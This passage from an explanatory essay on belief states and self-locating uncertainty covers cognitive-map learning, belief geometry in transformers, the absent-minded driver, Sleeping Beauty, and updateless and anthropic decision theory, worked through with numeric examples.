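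The robot could use longer descriptions, such as "there is a red door two rooms to my right". When it moves one room to the right, it has to change this to "one room to my right" and update every other description of this kind. On an outside map, only the robot's position changes. Such a map also lets the robot combine what it saw on different visits, plan a route through rooms it can't see, and pass on what it knows to another robot.

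However, the robot can't use an outside map to choose a direction until it has some idea of its position, and if it is wrong about its position, its predictions may all be wrong. A robot that sees a red door on its right can head for it even when completely lost. Each kind of representation is useful where the other fails, so a robot has reason to keep both and use its belief state to connect them.

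### Splitting one observation into several states

The robot was given the two floor plans, but an agent that has to learn its map doesn't know how many rooms there are. When it sees a blue door twice, it can't tell at first whether it's the same door. In *Clone-structured graph representations enable flexible learning and vicarious evaluation of cognitive maps*, George, Rikhye and colleagues (2021) proposed a method that lets one observation correspond to several hidden states, which they call clones.

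Suppose an agent has experienced the sequences A, C, E and B, C, D. A model that predicts from the latest observation alone will also allow A, C, D, because its prediction after C doesn't depend on what came before. With two clones of C, one can follow A and lead to E, and the other can follow B and lead to D. The designer gives every observation a fixed number of clones, and the learning procedure adjusts the probabilities of moving between clones to make the agent's past experience as likely as possible. Contexts that lead to different futures end up in different clones, while those with the same future can share one. For the long plan, "blue" needs three clones and "red" needs one.

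In one experiment, a simulated agent took 50,000 random steps in a room with 48 locations and only four colors. It received the colors and a code number for each action, but it wasn't told what the actions meant or that the room was two-dimensional. The graph it learned matched the room's layout, apart from a few redundant states. The method also worked in a 6 × 8 room that looked uniform except near the walls. In a 9 × 11 room of this kind, it failed to distinguish a few locations in the middle, where the agent may walk a long way without seeing anything new.

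The agent explored two overlapping rooms separately, and the method joined them into one map. The first room also contained a decoy copy of the overlapping area. While the agent walked inside the overlap, the clones for both the overlap and its copy were active, so its belief state held two candidate locations. As soon as it stepped outside, its observation ruled one out, and only the correct clones remained active.

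With these clones, an agent can build something like an outside map from sensations relative to itself. In a later experiment by Raju and colleagues, the agent's views and movements depended on which way it was facing. The learned graph had four clones for each location, one for each direction. In a second room with the same layout, the agent could walk around the edge and then find shortcuts through places it had never visited, because it reused the connections and only had to learn the new views.

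Raju and colleagues use this to question how neuroscientists interpret place cells, which are neurons that fire when an animal is in a particular area. Experimenters mark that area on a map of the room, which the animal doesn't have. Raju and colleagues argue that a place cell responds to a sequence of sensations that usually leads up to a place. They show that a model with clones reproduces more than a dozen known results about these cells, though it could do so without working the way the brain does.

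More direct evidence comes from Sun, Winnubst and colleagues (2025), in *Learning produces an orthogonalized state machine in the hippocampus*. They recorded thousands of neurons in each of 11 mice running along two virtual tracks, one with a water reward near the start and the other with it further on. The tracks looked the same except for a cue that indicated where the water would be, and each had four identical gray stretches. Early in training, the neurons responded similarly to places that looked alike. Over several days, their activity came to differ, first between the gray stretches of one track and then between matching places on the two tracks, until it was almost uncorrelated.

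At the beginning and end of the tracks, however, activity stayed similar in most mice. The mouse loses no useful information this way, because these places meet the criterion for a safe merge. Before the cue appears, the mouse can't know which track it is on, and after the reward, both tracks have the same future. Sun and colleagues compared the recordings with several models. Certain recurrent neural networks reached a similar final state, but only the clone-structured graph also went through the same stages of learning. This is good evidence that mice infer hidden states, but weaker evidence that they use this particular algorithm, since the mice varied and an untested model might fit as well.

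*Schema-based active inference supports rapid generalization of experience* (2026) uses a clone graph to learn a map of 105 locations that show only six tile colors. The original method needed observations that repeat exactly, which camera images never do. *Differentiable Clone-Structured Causal Graphs for End-to-End Cognitive Map Learning from Image Sequences* (2026) removes this requirement. In its tests, each location had a digit, and the agent saw a different handwritten sample of it on every visit. Depending on the environment, 95% to 100% of the visits assigned to a learned state were to that state's main location. The environments were small, and one was a 4 × 4 grid with four digits.

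### Belief states inside transformers

Researchers have also looked for belief states in transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models. To predict sequences, a network has to learn during training how the process that produces them works, much as the robot might learn a floor plan. Then, for each new sequence, it has to work out where in the process it is.

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, illustrate this with a process that repeats 0, 1 and a random digit forever. An observer who knows the process but joins at an unknown point gives each of the three phases a credence of 1/3. If the first two digits are 0 and 1, the next must be the random one. If they are 1 and 0, the next is equally likely to be the fixed 0 or the fixed 1. In both cases, and before the observer sees any digits, the next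 digit is equally likely to be 0 or 1. But the probabilities of later digits differ, so an observer who merged these three belief states would predict those digits less well.

For their main experiment, Shai and colleagues trained a small transformer on sequences from a process with three hidden states and three symbols. The possible belief states form a fractal inside a triangle, where each corner represents certainty that the process is in one particular hidden state. The researchers then fitted a linear map from the network's residual stream, the 64 numbers that its layers pass along and modify, to the correct belief states. The map's outputs reproduced the fractal, which emerged gradually during training. It still appeared when they fitted the map to 20% of the data and checked it on the rest, but disappeared when they shuffled the belief states among the inputs.

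Another process produced two random bits followed by a third that depended on whether the first two were equal. This process has 36 belief states, many of which give the same prediction for the next bit. Distances between the network's internal representations closely matched the distances between belief states (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match), but matched the distances between next-bit predictions much less well (R² = 0.31). The network had therefore kept distinctions that matter only for predicting later bits. But these processes had at most five hidden states, and the experiments didn't test whether the network used the beliefs it represented.

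The update rule works through a sequence one step at a time, while transformers process its parts in parallel. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) examines this conflict and finds that transformers' circuits depart from the ideal update in predictable ways.

Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026), in *Beliefs in feedback*, tested whether networks use their belief states. They trained transformers on the joint behavior of two simulated agents that react to each other, and found separate representations of the belief about each agent (R² of at least 0.992). When they replaced one of these beliefs with the belief from a different sequence, the network's predictions moved about 98% of the way to what the new belief implied. This is much stronger evidence than a correlation that the network uses its beliefs, although the replacement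 didn't work for every process they tried. Merging some of the observed symbols can also break the separation and force the network to use more dimensions, so a coarser description of the data doesn't always lead to a simpler belief state.

Separate beliefs about several processes take far fewer dimensions to represent than one joint belief. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, trained networks on five independent processes with three dimensions each. A joint belief needs 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, while five separate beliefs need only 5 × 2 = 10. The trained networks used about 10. When the processes were linked, so that separate beliefs lost information, the networks still learned separate beliefs early in training and added dimensions only later.

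A robot that keeps separate beliefs about the building's plan and its own room number can lose track of which combinations are possible. After the first blue door, the robot's credence in the short plan is 0.4, and its credence that it is in the fourth room of the row is 0.2. If it stored only these separate credences and multiplied them, it would assign a probability of 0.08 to being in the fourth room of a two-room building.

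Whether large language models have belief states of this kind is much less clear. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (Levinson, 2026) searched Gemma-2-9B for groups of features arranged like the triangle of beliefs. In five of the 13 candidate groups, position inside the shape predicted the next words better than any single feature did. This was not true of any of the three randomly assembled groups. Deliberately shifting the model's internal state also changed its text in the expected direction for only one of the five, a group whose features seem to track whether a text is in the first, second or third person. That group's score of 0.42 was not far above the best random group's 0.36. Levinson calls the findings preliminary. The true hidden states behind ordinary text are unknown, so there are no correct belief states to compare the model's with.

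## Choosing an action without knowing which position is one's own

Even an agent with an accurate belief state can find it hard to act if one choice takes effect at several of the positions it might occupy. The standard example comes from an economics paper, *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997). A man in a bar is planning his drive home. To get home, he has to leave the highway at the second exit, which is worth 4 to him. The first exit leads to a disastrous area, worth 0. If he drives past both, he has to spend the night in a motel, worth 1. The exits look alike, and when he reaches one he will not remember whether he has already passed another.

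If he plans to leave at every exit he gets 0, and if he plans to drive on at every exit he gets 1. He does better by leaving it to chance. If he continues with probability p at each exit, he gets home with probability p(1 − p) and reaches the motel with probability p², so his expected payoff is

V(p) = 4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p²

The best value of p is 2/3, which gives an expected payoff of 4/3. Even tossing a coin at each exit would give him 1.25. Random choice beats every fixed plan here only because one trip can take him through two decisions that he can't tell apart. Piccione and Rubinstein prove that when this can't happen, some fixed plan is always at least as good as choosing randomly.

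### Second thoughts on the highway

When the driver comes to an exit, he has to consider which one it is. Every trip takes him to the first exit, and two thirds of trips also take him to the second. Over many trips, a share of 1/(1 + 2/3) = 0.6 of his arrivals are at the first exit, so he gives that a credence of 0.6. If he is there, continuing with probability p is worth V(p), as it was in the bar. If he is at the second exit, it is worth p + 4(1 − p) = 4 − 3p. It seems that he should now maximize

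0.6 × (4p − 3p²) + 0.4 × (4 − 3p)

This is largest at p = 1/3, where it equals 1.8, compared with 1.6 at p = 2/3. So he apparently has reason to abandon his plan, although his goals haven't changed and he knew in the bar that he would reach an exit. If he follows this reasoning on every trip, he averages only V(1/3) = 1.

Changing the credence to match the new probability doesn't restore the driver's plan. If he keeps adjusting each to match the other, he ends up continuing with probability 4/9. A reader of Wei Dai's post *The Absent-Minded Driver* let the credence vary with p inside the formula, which makes the expected payoff (8p − 6p²)/(1 + p). The reader then explained that this is the wrong quantity to maximize because it counts a trip through both exits twice, although the driver collects only one payoff for it.

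| Method | Probability of continuing | Average payoff per trip |
|---|---|---|
| Planning in the bar | 2/3 | 1.33 |
| At an exit, with a fixed credence of 0.6 | 1/3 | 1.00 |
| At an exit, adjusting credence and choice until they agree | 4/9 | 1.19 |
| At an exit, with the credence varying inside the formula | 0.53 | 1.28 |

### One exit at a time

In *The Absent-Minded Driver*, Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997) denied that there was any paradox. They argued that a driver at one exit can decide only what to do there, so he should treat his action at the other exit as fixed, although he can expect to reason the same way at both.

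Suppose he continues with probability 2/3 at the other exit. If he leaves now, he gets 0 at the first exit and 4 at the second, so leaving is worth 0.4 × 4 = 1.6. If he continues, he gets an average of 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 4 = 2 from the first exit and 1 from the second, so continuing is also worth 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6. He is indifferent, so he has no reason to depart from the plan.

The two values agree for a general reason. The driver always reaches the first exit, where continuing gains him 4 − 3p compared with leaving. He reaches the second with probability p, where continuing loses him 3. Weighting each amount by the probability of reaching that exit and adding them gives (4 − 3p) − 3p = 4 − 6p, which is the slope of V(p). His expected gain from continuing just once is this slope divided by 1 + p, because his credences in the exits are 1/(1 + p) and p/(1 + p). At the best plan the slope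 is 0, so neither action is better. A companion note, *The Forgetful Passenger*, confirms that plans that are best in advance generally pass this test. Piccione and Rubinstein had already proved a similar result in their original paper.

The result of the test depends on the driver's credence about which exit he is at. Piccione and Rubinstein also consider a driver who divides the probability of each complete trip equally among the exits on it. His credence that he is at the first exit is 1/3 + 1/2 × 2/3 = 2/3. He then expects 5/3 from continuing and 4/3 from leaving, so he departs from the plan.

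*The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) replies to critics by asking why a driver should think that a change of mind affects only the present exit, when he knows he will face identical circumstances at the next one. It describes a driver who uses a program to calculate the rational probability of continuing at each exit. The program then offers to replace itself with one that continues with probability 1/3 from now on. If he believes that he refused any earlier offer, accepting is worth 1.8 and refusing is worth 1.6. In this version he can set his behavior at both exits. But if he accepts for this reason, he will accept at the first exit on every trip, and his average payoff will fall to 1.

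Aumann and colleagues' answer also requires that the driver can choose at random. If he can only leave or continue, his best plan is to continue at both exits. At an exit he then has a credence of 1/2 in each, so leaving once seems to be worth 2 instead of 1. If he plans to leave, he knows he is at the first exit and would rather continue. So no fixed plan passes the test, and Piccione and Rubinstein think the paradox is strongest in this case. *Remarks on the absentminded driver* holds instead that a driver may well evaluate his plan differently at an exit without having any serious reason to abandon it.

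Even with random choice, a plan that passes the test may not be a good one. In *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?*, Conitzer (2015) imagines that researchers wake Sleeping Beauty on exactly three days, erasing her memory each time. On each day she presses Left or Right. She gets $200 if she never presses Right, $300 if she does so once, nothing if twice, and $100 if three times. Suppose she assumes that she does the same thing on the other two days. Pressing Right today then raises her total from $200 to $300 if she presses Left on those days, and from nothing to $100 if she presses Right on them. So she presses Right every day and gets $100, although always pressing Left would have given her $200. Her mistake comes from choosing one action at a time, since no coin is involved and nobody disputes her credences.

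### Choosing the whole policy

Wei Dai introduced updateless decision theory (UDT), in which an agent chooses a policy, a rule that assigns an action to each input it might receive. The agent works out what the world would be like if it followed each policy everywhere, using the probabilities it had before its observations. It then takes the action the best policy assigns to its present input.

Wei Dai writes the highway as a short program that calls the driver's decision rule twice, each time with its own random number. If the rule returns "exit" on the first call, the payoff is 0. If it returns "exit" only on the second, the payoff is 4, and otherwise it is 1. To maximize the average payoff over the random numbers, the rule should return "exit" for one third of them. This is the same as the plan from the bar, and the calculation doesn't use a credence about which exit the driver is at.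 He also doesn't need a theory about influencing other minds. *Absent-minded driver dilemma* points out that his two choices agree because his memory is limited.

*Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024) recommends judging choices by their effect on the payoff expected before the start, particularly for AI systems and for teams that share a goal. This method is practical partly because it avoids having to define the agent's beliefs in situations it would never reach under its own policy.

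UDT also doesn't update on facts about the world, which is more than the driver's problem requires. Suppose someone completely reliable has tossed a fair coin. It landed tails, and he asks you for $100. Had it landed heads, he would have given you $10,000, but only if you were the sort of person who pays after tails. Before the toss, a policy of paying has an expected value of 1/2 × $10,000 − 1/2 × $100 = $4,950. An agent that follows UDT therefore pays, even though it knows the coin landed tails and it will get nothing in return. Many people find this hard to accept, and a person can agree with the driver's plan without agreeing to pay here.

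Armstrong (2011), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, reaches similar conclusions through a few principles. One is that agents can commit themselves to later decisions, provided their later selves remember the commitment and have the same goals. Another is that how a problem came about shouldn't matter if the choices, consequences and probabilities are the same. In his main example, researchers offer Beauty a coupon each time she wakes. It pays £1 if the coin landed tails. Suppose she and her later selves want to raise as much money as possible for one cause. Buying at price x loses x once after heads and gains 1 − x twice after tails, so the policy is worth

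1/2 × (−x) + 1/2 × 2(1 − x) = 1 − 3x/2

She should buy at any price below 2/3. If she cares about the average gain of the selves who wake, the doubling disappears and her limit is 1/2. These limits match the credences in tails that people defend in the usual debate, 2/3 and 1/2, but Armstrong derived them from only the fairness of the coin and her goals.

His anthropic decision theory extends this to agents who are not exact copies. He calls a restriction on the combinations of decisions that two agents can make a "linking". A linking is self-confirming if believing it leads both agents to make decisions that make it true. For two identical agents, "we will decide alike" is self-confirming, but "we will decide differently" is not, because even if both believe it, they will reason to the same decision. An agent that follows the theory adopts a self-confirming linking with anyone who would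 do the same, then maximizes expected utility given that linking and the ordinary probabilities of the worlds.

Suppose each agent has an independent 50% chance of liking the coupon's color enough to value it at 5 pence extra. The agents can still link their decisions if the price is below 2/3 of a pound or more than 5 pence above that. Armstrong admits that the theory is incomplete for agents who differ more than this, because they might disagree about how to divide the gains from cooperating.

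### Credences or preferences?

Armstrong's method also works when there is a copy of the robot in each room and the two plans are equally likely. Suppose every robot behind a blue door can buy a ticket for x that pays 1 if the building has the long plan. One robot can buy under the short plan and three can under the long one. If all the money goes into a shared fund, buying loses x under the short plan and gains 3(1 − x) under the long one, so it has a positive expected gain at any price below 0.75. If the robots instead want to maximize the average gain across all the robots in the building, buying loses x/2 under the short plan and gains 3(1 − x)/4 under the long one, so the price must be below 0.6.

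| What the robots want to maximize | Highest price worth paying | Rule that gives the same credence in the long plan |
|---|---|---|
| Money in a shared fund | 0.75 | SSA with SIA |
| Average gain of all robots in the building | 0.6 | SSA |
| Average gain of the robots that see blue | 0.5 | Compartmentalized conditioning |

Each of the three credences that the robots could not choose between now corresponds to a different goal. The reference class corresponds to the group whose average welfare the robots care about. If they include the hundred robots in the other town in that average, their limit rises from 0.6 to 0.746, just as their credence under SSA did. Armstrong noticed this parallel and thought it explained why reference classes seem so arbitrary.

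As a general interpretation of such results, Scott Garrabrant suggests that if an agent chooses policies for whole worlds, its probabilities describe its uncertainty about what the world is like, and the apparent probability of being in some position is part of its preferences. On this view, an agent that prefers a 99% indexical chance of a reward to a 1% chance prefers a world where 99% of its copies get the reward to one where 1% do. In ordinary cases, this doesn't change what the agent decides, because the agent multiplies probabilities by values, and moving a factor from one to the other leaves the product the same.

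The reading makes a difference if the agent's values don't simply add up over copies. Garrabrant asks which of two coin tosses people would prefer in a many-worlds universe. One destroys the Earth in half of the branches, and the other has an even chance of destroying it in all of them or in none. He thinks most would choose the first, because the Earth is then sure to survive in some branches. One reader replied that he would be indifferent if the toss decided whether a puppy was kicked instead. This suggests that people are especially concerned about losing everything, which they can express as a preference without inventing a new kind of probability.

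Wei Dai raises a related doubt about the independence axiom, on which the standard argument for maximizing expected utility relies. According to this axiom, for any outcomes A, B and C and any probability p above 0,

A is better than B exactly when (A with probability p, otherwise C) is better than (B with probability p, otherwise C)

The axiom is plausible when only one of the alternatives happens, because if C doesn't happen, it can hardly affect how good A is. But if p is the probability of being at one of two positions in the same world, both alternatives happen, and what happens at one position can affect the value of what happens at the other.

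In Wei Dai's example, someone copies you while you sleep, and you and the copy wake in identical rooms with three buttons. Button A gives whoever presses it vaccine A, and button B gives vaccine B. Button C gives vaccine A to the original and vaccine B to the copy. Exactly one vaccine works, each is equally likely to be it, and you want at least one of you to get it. If you both press A, or both press B, you succeed with probability 1/2. If you both press C, you are sure to succeed. Yet C seems to offer you an even chance of each vaccine, and if "I get vaccine A" and "I get vaccine B" are equally good, the axiom of independence implies that an even chance of each is no better than either.

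One can keep the axiom by applying it to whole worlds. Pressing C then leads to a world with one person vaccinated each way, which is better than a world where both get the same vaccine. I think this is the right repair, but it supports Wei Dai's conclusion about credences. Once the outcomes are whole worlds, each button has the same outcome whichever person you are, so the probability of being the original no longer matters to the choice. Piccione and Rubinstein came close to this point in observing that standard decision theory requires the possible states of the world to be independent of what the agent does. Whether the driver is at the second exit does depend on what he does, because he gets there only if he continues at the first.

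### What credences are still good for

The arguments so far work best for agents whose copies share a goal, but a selfish agent's copies each want everything for themselves. Armstrong considers a coin toss that creates one person after heads and two after tails, and calls the possible people Sleeping Beauty and Snow White. Heads produces each of them alone with probability 1/4. If Sleeping Beauty cares only about her own body, she is indifferent to what happens in a world that contains only Snow White. The coupon is then worth −x/4 + (1 − x)/2 to her, so she should pay at most 2/3 for it. If she cares about whichever person exists after heads, because that person is psychologically just like her, she should pay at most 1/2.

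So the theory gives selfish agents an answer, but only after they settle what counts as themselves in a world they may not be in. It also needs the principle that agents should make the same decision whenever the possible joint decisions and everyone's payoffs are the same, which Armstrong concedes a causal decision theorist could reject. Suppose water is about to flood room 4 of the long plan, and each of the three robots behind blue doors cares only about its own survival. Each wants to know how likely it is to be in room 4. They can avoid that question by choosing the policy with the best average result for the three, but weighting them equally is the indifference principle in another form.

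Credences are also useful for learning. Piccione and Rubinstein note that when an agent forgets nothing and has no copies, a policy is best in advance exactly when it is still best at every later step, given what the agent knows by then. A single robot can therefore update its belief state and decide as it goes, which takes far less computation than choosing a whole policy in advance. There are 2,046 possible series of between one and ten door colors, and 2²⁰⁴⁶ policies that answer "left" or "right" to each of them, but the robot only needs an answer for the series it sees. Wei Dai also grants that UDT is unsatisfying as an account of knowledge, because it never calculates the probability of being at a particular exit.

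Some philosophers hope to find the right credences by asking which ones lead to losses. Piccione and Rubinstein describe a bet that has the same structure as Sleeping Beauty. At each waking, Beauty can accept a bet that gains her $1.10 if the coin landed heads and loses her $1 if it landed tails. With a credence of 1/2 in heads, she accepts every time, so she gains $1.10 after heads and loses $2 after tails. A bookmaker can make her loss certain by also offering her a bet on Sunday that gains her $1.60 if the coin lands tails and loses her $1.50 if it lands heads. She accepts because the coin is fair, and she then loses 40 cents whichever way it lands. With a credence of 1/3 in heads, she would refuse the bet at each waking.

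But that depends on how she makes decisions. Causal decision theory evaluates an action by what it brings about, while evidential decision theory evaluates it by what she should expect on learning that she has chosen it. An evidential decision theorist with a credence of 1/2 in heads realizes that if she accepts now, she also accepts on the other day. She would then lose $2 on tails, so she refuses. The example of the robots' tickets shows how credences and decision theories combine when the money goes into a shared fund and the best limit to set in advance is 0.75.

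| | Credence of 0.5 in the long plan | Credence of 0.75 in the long plan |
|---|---|---|
| Causal: counts only its own ticket | buys below 0.5 | buys below 0.75 |
| Evidential: counts every copy's ticket | buys below 0.75 | buys below 0.9 |

A robot that has a credence of 0.75 and also counts three tickets under the long plan takes the number of robots into account twice. The causal robot with a credence of 0.75 and the evidential robot with a credence of 0.5 make the same purchases, so nobody could tell them apart by their purchases alone.

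*The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (2023) studies general versions of these two successful pairs. The pairs allow the same policies whenever the agent cannot face the same situation twice in one course of events. In the driver's problem they allow different policies, though both allow the best plan. The evidential driver needs the same credence of 2/3 that led the causal driver to the wrong choice, because that credence weights each complete trip by its probability under the plan. His expected payoff at an exit is then V(p), as it was in the bar.

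Conitzer proves that the causal pair is reliable for a large class of problems he calls additive. In these, Beauty's actions don't affect how often she wakes or what she knows, and the total payoff is the sum of the payoffs for each action. If her credences follow SSA with SIA, as the answer 1/3 does, choosing the best action each time she wakes also gives the best expected total, as judged in advance. A causal decision theorist who answers 1/2 sometimes does worse. The evidential pair is less secure. In *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists* (2017), Conitzer constructs bets that guarantee a loss for evidential decision theorists, including those who answer 1/2, whom the philosopher Rachael Briggs had thought were safe.

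These results favor 1/3 for anyone who already accepts causal decision theory, but they don't show that it is the correct credence. Armstrong objects that such arguments assume Beauty cares about losses at other wakings as if they were her own. Conitzer is also cautious, and gives an example in which a plainly wrong credence earns more money. A coin has a 99% chance of landing heads. If it does, Beauty plays his three-day game, and if it lands tails, she gets $100 each time she presses Left. With the correct 99% credence in heads, she always presses Right and averages $99, but with 99% credence in tails, she always presses Left and averages $201.

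*Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) extends the causal pair to agents whose choices other people predict. In Newcomb's problem, an agent can take a closed box alone or together with an open box containing $1,000. A predictor has put $1,000,000 in the closed box only if he expected the agent to leave the open one. A causal decision theorist ordinarily takes both, because it is too late to change what is in them. But if the predictor works by simulating the agent, the agent may be the simulation, in which case its choice determines whether he fills the closed box. If the agent has a credence of 1/2 in being the simulation, leaving the open box is worth 1/2 × $1,000,000 − 1/2 × $1,000 = $499,500 more than taking it.

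Cooper and colleagues prove that if the other party's behavior depends smoothly on the agent's policy, there are always credences under which a causal decision theorist can accept the policy that is best in advance. If the dependence has sudden jumps, no reasonable rule for credences always works. The credences can also be very strange. In one example, a prisoner has a twin who reasons much as she does and will make the same decision twice. To reach the best policy, she must assign a credence of 6/7 to being one of six simulations in her twin's head. Someone who accepts this is choosing beliefs to fit the action, and it would be simpler to choose the policy directly.

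### What the model has to contain

An agent that chooses policies still has to know where its choices take effect. Wei Dai's program gives the right answer because it calls the driver's rule at both exits. A driver whose model treated the first exit as already behind him would see only a choice between a payoff of 4 for leaving and 1 for continuing. He would always leave at the first exit and end up in the disastrous area. The agent therefore has to find every position in its world-model at which it would receive its present input. This is the indexing problem again, but the agent can stop once it has the full set of solutions. In the factorial program, for example, it would need the equation that picks out the eleven possible calls, but not a probability for each.

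Suppose the robots behind the long plan's three blue doors need to open a lock in room 3, which opens only if one robot arrives from room 2 and another from room 4 at the same time. The robot in room 2 has to go right and the one in room 4 has to go left, but they run the same software and both see blue, so any fixed rule for "blue" sends them in the same direction and fails. If each goes right with probability p, they succeed with probability p(1 − p), so the best policy is to toss a fair coin, which works a quarter of the time. To work this out, a robot must know that rooms 2 and 4 have blue doors and what moving from each would do. The answer is the same whether it gives each of the three rooms a credence of 1/3 or has no opinion about which one it is in.

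The original robot, alone in the building, has to take the probabilities of the rooms into account. Someone put it in one room at random, so "the robot is in room 2" and "the robot is in room 4" describe different possible worlds, only one of which is actual. A policy's expected payoff depends on how likely each of these worlds is. If the robot wants to reach a red door and has just seen a blue one, moving right succeeds from the short plan's first room (prior probability 1/4) and the long plan's second room (1/8). Moving left succeeds only from the long plan's fourth room (1/8). A policy of moving right after seeing blue is therefore three times as likely to work as one of moving left. The robot would reach the same decision from its updated credences, which are 0.6 that moving right will succeed and 0.2 that moving left will.
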